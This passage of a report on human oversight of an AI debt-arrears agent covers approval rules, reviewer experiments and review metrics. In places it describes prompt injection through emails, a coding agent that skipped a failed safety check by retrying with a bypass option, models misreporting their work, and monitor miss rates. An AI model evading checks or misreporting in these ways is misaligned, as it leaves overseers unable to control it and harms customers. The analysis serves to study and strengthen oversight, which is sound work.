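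The lower the error rate, the more time a clerk who reviews everything spends for each wrong action she sees. That time is the minutes per review divided by the error rate. At ten minutes per review and a 5% error rate, it is 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 minutes. If a better payment query cuts wrong suspensions to 1.25%, it rises to 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours. Whether the review is worth that much time depends on the harm and on how much of it the company could undo later.

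The next table sorts the arrears agent's acts, using the error rates assumed in the impact assessment.

| Act | Harm from a mistake | Can the company undo it? | Error rate | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a reminder | Slight | A correction is usually enough | Unknown | Agent |
| Agrees a plan within policy | Slight | Usually | Unknown | Agent, within limits in the billing system |
| Refuses a plan | Serious if suspension follows | Yes, if someone notices in time | Unknown | Clerk, until the company has measured the rate |
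| Reports to the credit bureau | Serious | It can withdraw the report, but not a lender's refusal | 5% | Clerk |
| Suspends the line | Serious | It can restore the line, but not missed calls | 5%, or 1.25% with the new query | Clerk |
| Deletes a payment record | Serious | Perhaps not | Unknown | Nobody: the agent has no permission |

When the error rate for a serious action is unknown, a human should approve each one at first. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the company needs about 300 careful reviews in a row that find no mistake. An agent that erred 1% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes in 300 cases. With 240 suspensions a month, this would take more than five weeks, and the count would restart with each new version of the model.

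### The automation boundary

Nannini and colleagues call the line between actions an agent takes alone and actions a human must confirm the *automation boundary*. They treat it as part of the risk management that the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. The provider has to specify which actions fall on each side and what makes the agent escalate a case. Deployers should be able to move the boundary, because the acceptable level of autonomy varies with the field and with their tolerance for risk.

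Nannini and colleagues want deployers to set a default for each type of decision and have the system flag particular cases for closer review, using signals such as the model's confidence, the vulnerability of the person affected and any unusual pattern of actions. The phone company could let its agent agree plans alone but have a clerk review any case in which the customer mentions a carer or a hospital. The researchers reject broad categories such as "all financial actions require approval", because a person would then have to confirm every routine small payment, while a large payment close to a sanctions-screening limit would get no extra scrutiny.

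Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that no existing enforcement system can do all this. The model's confidence is also a weak signal of whether an action needs a human's approval. An unmatched payment at the bank is a better signal because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets the case.

### The rule of 2

The AEPD also offers a minimum security rule called the *rule of 2*. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026) lists its three risk factors. The agent can:

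1. process untrusted input;
2. access sensitive data;
3. take autonomous action.

An agent may combine two of these, but all three only with human oversight.

The rule comes from browser security. The AEPD dates it to 2021 and cites Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. In Chromium's version, programmers should combine no more than two of three things: untrusted input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges. Meta and others have since adapted the rule to agents.

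The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers emails automatically. The agent combines three factors: anyone can write to it, it can read sensitive information on the user's systems, and it can send replies or alter its own memory. An email with hidden instructions could make it send out the user's files. When an agent has all three factors, the AEPD wants human supervision of any action that has an effect inside or outside the organisation. In practice, a person has to examine each such action and allow or refuse it before it happens, because a supervisor who learns of it afterwards can't get the files back. The reviewer needs to judge the action against what the organisation wants done, since the email that prompted it may be an attack.

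The arrears agent has all three factors because it reads customers' emails, consults their billing records and changes their accounts. Applied strictly, the rule would require a clerk to approve every reply. The company could instead remove a factor. For example, a model without tools could read each email and return only a fixed code, such as "wants instalments", and a number from one to three. Ordinary software would check these values and pass them to the agent, which would never see the email. A customer could still lie about her circumstances, but she couldn't pass the agent an instruction to cancel her debt. However, the agent would lose the detail in her message, including the reason she can't pay.

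The AEPD presents the rule as a starting point focused on cybersecurity. The rule would not have helped the customer who paid by bank transfer, because nobody attacked the agent.

### Enforcing approval outside the model

The company could write "ask a clerk before suspending anyone" in the agent's instructions, but Nannini and colleagues regard such a line as a suggestion that the model might not follow. An instruction hidden in an email can override the line, and training may have rewarded the model for evading oversight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that failed a safety check when it tried to deploy software, then tried again with an option that skipped the check. Feng and colleagues add that an agent may have difficulty reliably identifying which actions are consequential.

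The approval rule therefore belongs in the software that carries out the action. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this arrangement for its coding agent. A *sandbox* limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, and a separate policy determines when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's developer documentation also describes rules that can allow a type of command, forbid it, or require asking a person first. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise separates permission from autonomy. At its level A2, an agent may take part in a consequential action but cannot proceed until a person or an equivalent outside check confirms it.

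At the phone company, the network controls would reject any suspension order without a clerk's approval. The approval should specify the account, the action and the amount owed. It should expire after a day and come from a login the agent cannot use. If the customer pays before the order arrives, the amount no longer matches and the order fails.

### How people handle permission requests

Most of the published data come from coding agents. Anthropic's post on building auto mode reports that users of its agent Claude Code accept 93% of permission requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%, but also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In the company's experiment, however, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers rejected a clearly dangerous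 command.

Many users avoid approval requests by allowing commands in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program.

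Experience changes how people supervise agents. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy Anthropic*. They may be watching and stepping in when needed instead of approving each step, or they may be setting harder tasks that go wrong more often. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so the rise in automatic approval may also partly reflect users changing a setting to suit themselves, according to the study's text as reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

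These figures may not apply to debt collection. A programmer who approves a bad command often damages her own project and finds out, while a clerk who approves a wrong suspension harms a stranger and may never hear about it. Anthropic also sells the automated check that it compared with its human testers.

### Whether long runs make review impractical

OpenAI argues that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to ask permission to open a web page. OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer a second model that reviews requests in place of the user. Anthropic's reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. In an early test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The system turns to the user after the reviewing model refuses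 three requests in a row or 20 in a session.

The objection is convincing for individual steps. If every case took 20 steps, the arrears agent would take 240,000 steps a month, and it would be absurd for clerks to approve them all. But only 840 of those steps, or 0.35%, report or suspend a customer. Anthropic's study classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible, according to jc-aiwiki. Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even when its automated check is running.

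Waiting also does little harm in a debt case that lasts for weeks. Nannini and colleagues propose pausing only the steps that depend on the action under review. While a clerk considers one suspension, the agent can continue with other work. After she decides, the agent checks the facts again before acting.

Requiring approval in advance is harder to justify when delay causes harm, such as when a thief is running up charges on a stolen phone. If the law allows the automated decision, the company might let the agent block the line immediately and have a person review the block within an hour. Approval is also ineffective when clerks have only seconds for each case. The company then needs to add clerks, have the agent take fewer consequential actions, or apply the safeguards for automated decisions.

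### What each option costs and buys

The next table compares the options for the arrears agent. A full review takes ten minutes. Of the month's 840 credit reports and suspensions, 42 are wrong. The last column shows how many wrong actions a clerk examines before they take effect, though she may miss some of the errors.

| Option | Reviews a month | Hours | Wrong acts examined in time, out of 42 |
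|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every report and suspension | 840 | 140 | 42 |
| Approve every agreed payment plan as well | 3,840 | 640 | 42, plus any wrong plans |
| Approve the agent's plan for each account at the start | 12,000, at two minutes each | 400 | Few or none |
| Approve only for debts over $200 | 210 | 35 | About 10 |
| Approve only where records show a warning sign | 210 | 35 | About 30 |
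| Check a random tenth | 84 | 14 | About 4 |
| Warn the customer, wait two weeks and review objections | 126 | 21 | About 20 |

**Approving each action** means that a person checks every customer's case, which takes most of one full-time job. The AEPD suggests that companies consider having two people verify each act that greatly affects people, which would double the 140 hours to 280. Reviewing the 3,000 payment plans as well would take another 500 hours, mostly spent confirming that customers got what they asked for. Reviewing refusals is a better use of time. If the agent refused 300 requests a month, a clerk could review them all in 50 hours.

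Users reject many of the plans that agents propose, which suggests that plan approval is a useful check, although some of those users may just be refining their own instructions. Plan approval suits work where the facts are known at the start, such as refunding 500 customers after a billing error, because a clerk can check the method and the list of accounts once. In a debt case, approval at the start would catch few problems because relevant facts emerge later.

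A threshold based on the size of the debt mainly protects the company's money, since a customer who loses her phone over $40 is as badly off as one who loses it over $400. The table assumes that errors are equally common in large and small debts, so reviewing a quarter of the cases finds about a quarter of the errors. It also assumes that warning signs, such as an unmatched payment, pick out three-quarters of the errors, though they still miss most misread messages.

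Random sampling protects few customers, but it measures the error rate. Four errors among 84 cases would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 12%. After a year, 50 errors among 1,008 cases would narrow the range to about 3.7–6.5%. The company needs a random sample even if it uses a threshold, because otherwise it learns nothing about the cases below the threshold.

A delay helps only if somebody has a reason to look at the case before the delay ends. A warning gives the customer that reason, and she knows whether she paid. In the table, we assume that 15% of customers object, including about half of those the agent has wronged. The other wronged customers may be in hospital, may have stopped opening the company's emails or may not understand the warning.

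Combining a delay with approval can take less staff time than approval alone. If a fifth of the 840 customers settle their debts after the warning, clerks have 672 cases left, which take 112 hours. An EU company could add 50 hours for refusals and ten hours for a random sample of 60 agreed plans, for a total of 172 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. A UK company could lawfully rely on warnings, warning signs and a random sample, which would take at most 70 hours. It would still owe the safeguards to everyone it reported or suspended, and handling complaints would take up some of the time it saved.

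## What experiments show about human reviewers of automated decisions

A clerk who approves the arrears agent's suspensions protects customers only if she notices the wrong ones. Researchers have studied how well people check machines since the 1990s, when a typical worry was that pilots would trust an autopilot so much that they stopped monitoring it. They distinguish two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong advice, such as approving the suspension of a customer who has paid. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

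### The spacecraft experiments

In a 2010 experiment at the Berlin Institute of Technology, described in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey recruited 88 engineering students to look after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose seven faults by hand, and had to pass a test on another day. An automated aid then proposed a diagnosis for each fault, which the students could accept or first check by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them always to check it. They also gave the students two small tasks to do at the same time.

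The aid gave students five or 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. For half the students, it had also made an error at the beginning. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the early error accepted the later wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to seven people.

Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the data they needed. The other five had opened everything that would have shown them the diagnosis was wrong, but four of them apparently took in little of what they saw, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". In earlier experiments with the same simulation, between 20% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in some of those experiments up to half of the people who did so had opened all the relevant data.

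This weakens the access logs that the phone company might rely on as evidence. A log can expose a bad review by showing that a clerk approved a suspension without opening the payment history. But if she did open it, the log can't prove that she reviewed it properly, because she may have looked at it the way those four students looked at their gauges.

Reichenbach and colleagues expected users to trust an aid more and check it less each time it was right, and to check it more each time they caught an error. Students who saw an early failure did check more afterwards, covering 97.4% of the necessary data, against 92.0% for the others. However, checking did not decline over the two-hour session, and students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than those who had seen five. But a clerk does her job for months and rarely learns that she approved a wrong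 suspension, so nothing may ever prompt her to check more.

Seeing one kind of failure does not necessarily prepare people for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a similar simulation. Some experienced the alarm failing to go off during training, while the others were only told that it might. Those who had experienced the failure relied less on the alarm afterwards and made fewer omission errors, but they were no better at spotting a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, a clerk who has practised on wrongly flagged accounts might still miss an illness that the agent never mentioned.

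Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Complacency, meaning too little monitoring, occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not eliminate it. These findings can be reconciled with the Berlin results, where students who had seen a failure did better than those who had only a warning but still made errors. The company should expect training to reduce the mistakes its clerks let through, but should still plan for some.

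### Professionals who ignored good advice

The spacecraft experiments tested students on a technical problem that had a correct answer. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage experiment with professionals making decisions about people. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, conducted the study.

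1. The researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each did sums for five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.
2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI ignored both characteristics.
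3. They asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals to choose between two applicants, 12 times over. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's grades.

The professionals' pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen. The researchers also told them which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

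The advice made almost no difference to how well they chose.

| | No AI | With the generic AI | If they had always followed the generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: points repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| HR staff: sums completed by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did about as well as they would have by picking at random. Even when the AI's grades favored one applicant by the widest possible margin, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

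The AI's small influence was enough to change who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while the generic AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The generic AI's effect on women is less clear. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that it turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The detailed analysis in the researchers' full report shows that the preference for women shrank overall and reversed among male professionals.

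The researchers had also worried that a prejudiced person could use a fair AI's advice as a baseline and adjust it more precisely to suit their prejudice. They found no sign of this, because the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support that, but not because the professionals obeyed the machine. In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues identify *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. So a company can't assume that its reviewers' mistakes will all be in one direction. A clerk who distrusts the arrears agent might cancel sound suspensions and still approve wrong ones.

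The tasks were artificial, and it is hard to see how an HR manager could tell from someone's age and income how many sums they could do. The models had also been trained on the same 528 applicants, so following them would probably have helped less with new applicants. A clerk who can look up a customer's payments has much better information than these professionals had.

### What reviewers report about themselves

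After the experiment, professionals who had used the discriminatory AI rated it just as fair as the others rated the fair one, although the researchers had told them what it was. People's reported reliance on the AI was unrelated to how often they followed it.

This is a reason to doubt surveys about oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI reported checking its output, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The organisations may have answered honestly, like the employers in the ICO's recruitment study who thought that people were making their decisions. But they were reporting what they believed about their checking, and the phone company would learn more by counting the errors its clerks catch.

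Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions turned out to be right. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are. But the arrears clerk works for the company that is owed the money, so she might side with the company in doubtful cases even if she has no bias towards machines.

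### When people copy a biased machine

In another hiring experiment, people followed the AI much more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled their race. Participants first chose without AI, then with suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the amount of bias. According to the article's headline, participants' choices mirrored the bias. One possible remedy reduced it by 13%.

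These results may differ from the Joint Research Centre's because people faced a different kind of choice. When four candidates are equally good, nobody has a reason based on merit to reject the AI's suggestion. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and they had opinions about all of these. If that explanation is right, reviewers are most likely to follow the AI in close cases. For the phone company, a close case might be a customer who has missed one instalment but has a plausible excuse, and clerks may adopt whatever the agent recommends.

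### Whether a person and a machine do better together

The results of a single experiment may reflect its task more than how people generally behave. A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Thomas Malone and a colleague at MIT, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 28 October 2024, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment had measured how people did alone, how AI did alone and how the two did together, so the researchers could compare the combination with whichever of the two did better alone. This is a demanding standard, because a weak reviewer paired with a strong system can improve a great deal and still do worse than the system alone.

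On average, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), they often fell short on decision tasks but showed much more promise on creative ones. They had the best prospects where people already outperformed the AI, according to MIT Sloan's longer account. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong.

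The phone company's reviewer should therefore have some advantage over the agent. A clerk who can search the bank's records for unmatched payments will find transfers that the agent's query missed, but one who sees only what the agent saw has to be better than the agent at interpreting it.

The finding doesn't show that companies should remove reviewers from decisions like suspensions. Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a safeguard is meant to prevent one kind, such as wrongful suspensions. Suppose a clerk reviews a month's 240 suspensions, 12 of them wrong. She stops nine of the 12 but also cancels 11 of the 228 correct ones. Her review raises the total number of mistakes from 12 to 14, even though it cuts wrongful suspensions from 12 to three.

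| | Agent alone | Agent and clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Customers wrongly suspended | 12 | 3 |
| Customers wrongly spared | 0 | 11 |
| Total mistakes | 12 | 14 |

By the standard of the meta-analysis, the clerk has made the system worse. But the company can suspend the 11 customers next week if they still haven't paid, while nine people have kept the phone service they had paid for. Whether the review helped depends on how the company weighs the two kinds of mistake, and it should decide that before it measures its clerks' performance.

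### Explanations and warnings

The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers spot errors is discouraging. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people often followed wrong recommendations, and became more likely to accept a model's output when it came with an explanation, whether or not the output was correct. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also saw an explanation, in the form of a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics, but mostly relied on their own judgement. So explanations don't always make people compliant, but neither finding suggests that they help people tell good advice from bad.

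Sargeant and colleagues examine two ways of using a model's own uncertainty instead. Under *selective abstention*, the system hides its prediction when it is unsure and the reviewer decides alone. Under *selective friction*, she always sees the prediction, but an uncertain one carries a yellow flag. Both need a measure of uncertainty, and the paper uses *entropy*. If a model gives one outcome a probability of *p* and the other 1 − *p*, the entropy is

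H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when the model assigns one outcome a probability of 100%, and 1 when it assigns both outcomes 50%. A prediction with 95% confidence has an entropy of about 0.29, and one with 60% confidence has an entropy of about 0.97. If a company set the threshold at 0.8, the system would flag every prediction with a probability *p* between about 24% and 76%.

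Hiding the uncertain predictions relies on the assumption that people judge those cases better without help, which Sargeant and colleagues consider often unwarranted. Hiding them could also treat groups differently. A model tends to be less certain about people with thin credit records, who may belong disproportionately to groups that lenders have excluded in the past. Those people would face slower and less consistent decisions, which Sargeant and colleagues argue could amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. The researchers prefer the yellow flag on legal grounds, though it carries some of the same risk, and they say it is uncertain whether flags improve decisions.

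The customer who paid by bank transfer would have had no flag, and the clerk might have taken that to mean the account needed less attention. The method also requires the model's probabilities to match how often it is right, and Sargeant and colleagues point out that the probabilities from accurate models often don't.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Drawing on research of this kind, he argues that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies cause two further harms. They make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, because an agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable algorithm can promise that an official will check each result. When the algorithm harms someone, the policies also let the agency and its supplier blame the official who failed to stop it.

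Green would replace human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirically that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

Green's argument is strongest where reviewers have little chance of succeeding. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that he told the Financial Times, in comments about the bans Google's software imposes on Gmail accounts, that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. The clerk who approves 12 suspensions in under a minute is in the same position. Her employer would find it hard to justify letting an agent with a 5% error rate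 cut off phones by itself, but her approval makes the arrangement look respectable.

However, people can oversee algorithms in some conditions. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, 35 of the 44 students who had not seen the system fail rejected its wrong diagnosis, as did 42 of the 44 who had. The students had training, access to the raw data and a warning. Reviewers in many organisations have none of these, but an organisation can provide them. On this evidence, Green has better grounds for demanding proof that oversight works than for doubting that it can.

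Gaudeul and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis but propose a less drastic remedy. They would keep human reviewers without relying on them alone. An organisation would give reviewers guidance on when to override the system, ask them to justify their overrides, and tell them how their decisions turned out. It would also monitor the combined results of people and AI for bias, since testing only the AI misses any bias the reviewers add. These proposals are based on the experiment's findings and on workshops with experts and policymakers. They are reasonable, but the experiment did not test whether they work.

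Another reply is that accuracy is only part of what a person contributes. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the EU AI Act, treats fairness as including accountability and empathy as well as equal treatment. Experiments that count correct answers do not measure whether someone listened to the customer whose employer had cut her hours, or whether anyone will answer for the decision. This is a good reason to give her a person to talk to, but a poor reason to trust a silent approval step, since a clerk who never reads her message offers no empathy and little accountability.

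Green wrote about governments, and only part of his proposal applies to a private company. The phone company already has to justify the agent and its safeguards in its impact assessment, but there is no equivalent of the public approval he proposed. Blame also shifts differently, because the company stays legally responsible for a wrong suspension but can still discipline the clerk and leave the faulty payment query unfixed.

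### From one recommendation to a chain of acts

Most of this research tests a single recommendation. In the Anthropic experiment, which is closer to approving an agent's actions, only 143 of 1,053 testers rejected a dangerous command. The next table applies the different results to the 12 wrong suspensions.

| People tested | Share who let the mistake through | Wrong suspensions that would take effect, out of 12 |
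|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft students who had seen the aid fail | 4.5% | Fewer than 1 |
| Spacecraft students who had not | 20.4% | 2 or 3 |
| Participants in earlier spacecraft experiments | 20–75% | 2 to 9 |
| Anthropic's testers of a coding agent | 86% | 10 |

These figures vary too widely for a company to use one in its impact assessment as the error rate for a debt-collection clerk. They also count people who each missed one mistake. A clerk who misses unmatched payments will probably miss them every time, so the company's result could depend heavily on who is working that day.

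Some findings should still apply to agents built on language models, because they concern the reviewer rather than the type of machine. People can look at evidence without taking it in, and they cannot reliably report how much they rely on a system. After experiencing a failure, they get better at checking for that kind of failure.

The students' success rate is much less likely to carry over to clerks reviewing an agent's decisions. When the spacecraft's aid was wrong, gauges one click away showed conflicting readings. An agent's error may lie many steps back, and every later step may be consistent with it. A clerk who checks only whether each step in the log follows from the one before will then miss the error.

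The length of the chain makes this worse. Suppose a case has 20 steps, an error is equally likely in any of them, and the clerk reads the last five. She would see the faulty step in a quarter of the cases that contain an error. Even if she recognised it 80% of the time, about as often as the students who had not experienced a failure did, she would catch only 20% of the errors. Reading all 20 steps in a ten-minute review would leave her 30 seconds for each. She would do better to skip most of the log and check the facts the decision depends on, such as what the bank received and what the customer wrote.

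Baum and Laux distinguish *complementary intelligence*, in which a person forms a judgement independently of the machine, from *hybrid intelligence*, in which she forms it partly through the machine's representation of the case. The students could read the gauges themselves, so their judgement could be largely independent. A clerk who knows a customer only through the agent's notes relies on the agent's version of events, so her agreement adds little as a check.

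Rejecting an agent's decision can also take more effort than approving it. In the hiring and lending experiment, choosing either applicant took one click. A clerk who refuses a suspension may have to reopen the account and contact the customer, while one who approves it has nothing more to do. Unlike the spacecraft's aid, an agent can also produce a fluent justification for each step and answer the clerk's objections. Both differences probably make approval more likely, though the experiments described here did not measure either.

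Baum and Laux suggest that the speed, opacity and scale of agents may make any oversight that reacts to their actions ineffective, but that limits set in advance could still work. This objection applies more strongly to supervising an agent's every step than to reviewing 12 suspensions a day.

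## Setting up the reviewer's work and testing it

The phone company has to turn the legal tests and the experimental evidence into a job a clerk can do. Some of the most practical advice comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the power to overrule the system, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds specific controls. Neither document binds a phone company, and the EDPS describes the checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not a test of compliance.

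### What the reviewer sees

The clerk should see the evidence before she sees the agent's account of it. For a suspension or a credit report, her screen needs four things:

- today's balance, from the billing system;
- the payments the bank has received, including unmatched ones that could be this customer's;
- the customer's messages, in full;
- the reminders and warnings the company sent, with dates.

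There is a legal reason to include sources the agent never used. In AI guidance written before the 2025 Act, the ICO warns that reviewers who can use only the system's own data are arguably not considering any additional factors, so their decisions may count as solely automated. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the March draft, tells organisations to give reviewers "all relevant data and original facts" that the system used. That advice concerns reviews that customers request afterwards, but a clerk who decides beforehand needs the facts just as much.

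The reviewer should read the agent's explanation last. AI developers' 2026 reports show that models can misreport their own work, so an agent's statement that it searched every payment channel doesn't prove that it did. A true explanation can also mislead. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

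The EDPS also recommends showing a confidence score with each output. The arrears agent can give a wrong output a high score, so a list of the records it did not search would be more useful to the clerk.

Showing the clerk more evidence also reveals more of the customer's private information. The EDPS recommends masking sensitive data that a reviewer does not need. The clerk has to read a message about chemotherapy if it explains the arrears, but she does not need to see whom the customer calls.

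### Her judgement first, or the agent's proposal

The clerk could form her own view before she sees the agent's proposal, or start from the proposal and check it. If she judges first, the proposal cannot influence her initial judgment. The EDPS cites an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI's suggested ratings. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Judging first also leaves a record the company can use to count how often the clerk changes her answer after seeing the agent's, and how often the change is an improvement.

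Starting from the proposal is quicker and gives the clerk something definite to check, such as the claim that no payment has arrived since 3 March. It may also keep her from committing to an answer of her own and then defending it against good advice. The EDPS suggests asking the reviewer to decide first where time allows, but wants auditors to assess which order works better in each system.

Hiding the agent's proposal from the clerk achieves little in a suspension queue, since every account there is one the agent proposed to suspend. The company can instead ask the clerk for facts before asking for a verdict. The clerk first enters what the customer owes today, whether any unmatched payment could be the customer's, and whether the customer has any unanswered requests. The screen then shows the agent's answers to the same three questions, along with its proposal. If any answers differ, the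 software blocks the order until the clerk has resolved the difference.

This seems to be the best arrangement for the arrears agent, but the company should test it. The test would need about 80 wrong cases under each order to reliably detect whether one order raised the clerks' success rate from 60% to 80%.

### Time and training

Reviewing the month's 840 credit reports and suspensions at ten minutes each takes seven hours every working day. One clerk could barely manage that, and a few difficult cases would force her to skim the rest. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks during reviews. The phone company could use two clerks, limit each to 25 reviews a day, and let any remaining orders wait until the next morning.

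The ICO wants reviewers to learn how the system works, when and why it may mislead them, and roughly how often it is wrong. With 42 wrong acts a month, the clerks should expect about two a day between them. They can use this as a rough check on themselves, because they would be very unlikely to go a week without cancelling anything if they were paying attention.

Training should include cases the agent got wrong, such as the bank transfer and the misread message. The EDPS also advises telling reviewers which kind of mistake does more harm. The clerks should know that the company would rather wait a week for its money than cut off someone who has paid. As the EDPS checklist recommends, the clerks should occasionally decide cases without the agent, so the company can see whether they are still able to.

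### Freedom to disagree

The EDPS describes two public systems in which staff could, in theory, overrule the software. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the category, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia, the Robodebt system compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and claimed debts where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many notices went out without proper review.

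The phone company is also collecting debts, and it would repeat the Australian mistake if it set its clerks a target for money recovered. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, calls for reviewers who are independent and can influence senior decisions. The clerks could therefore report to the head of compliance instead of the head of collections. Approving and cancelling should take the same number of clicks and both require a written reason, so that approving is not easier.

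Clerks also need the power to halt every suspension when they notice a pattern, which the EDPS calls "stop-the-line" authority, and they need to be able to use it without risking their jobs. If a clerk misses an error, the company should first ask why the agent made it and why her screen didn't show it, and only then ask what she did wrong. Otherwise the clerks will learn to hide their mistakes, and the payment query will keep missing bank transfers.

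### What the usual measures can hide

The *override rate* is the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reject. According to the EDPS, an outside audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the system was good or the officers weren't thinking for themselves.

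Suppose the agent is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The clerk catches a share *d* of those errors and wrongly cancels a share *f* of the correct cases. Then

override rate = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the clerk wrongly cancels 1% of the agent's correct acts. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time and she catches 70% of its errors, she overrides about 4.5% of its acts. If the agent is wrong 3.5% of the time and she catches every error, her override rate is also about 4.5%. Out of 840 acts, about 13 wrong ones reach customers in the first situation and none in the second. The company should still track the override rate, because a sudden change means either the agent or the reviewing has changed.

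*Time per case* can help identify bad reviews, but it can't prove that a review was good. Nobody can read a customer's messages and check her payments in four seconds. But a clerk who spends ten minutes on a case may have the file open without working on it, and she may do this more often if she knows the company is timing her. A short review can also be good, since an unmatched payment for exactly the right amount settles the case at once.

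*Agreement between reviewers* looks impressive when almost every case has the same answer. If two clerks each approved a random 95% of cases without reading them, they would still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

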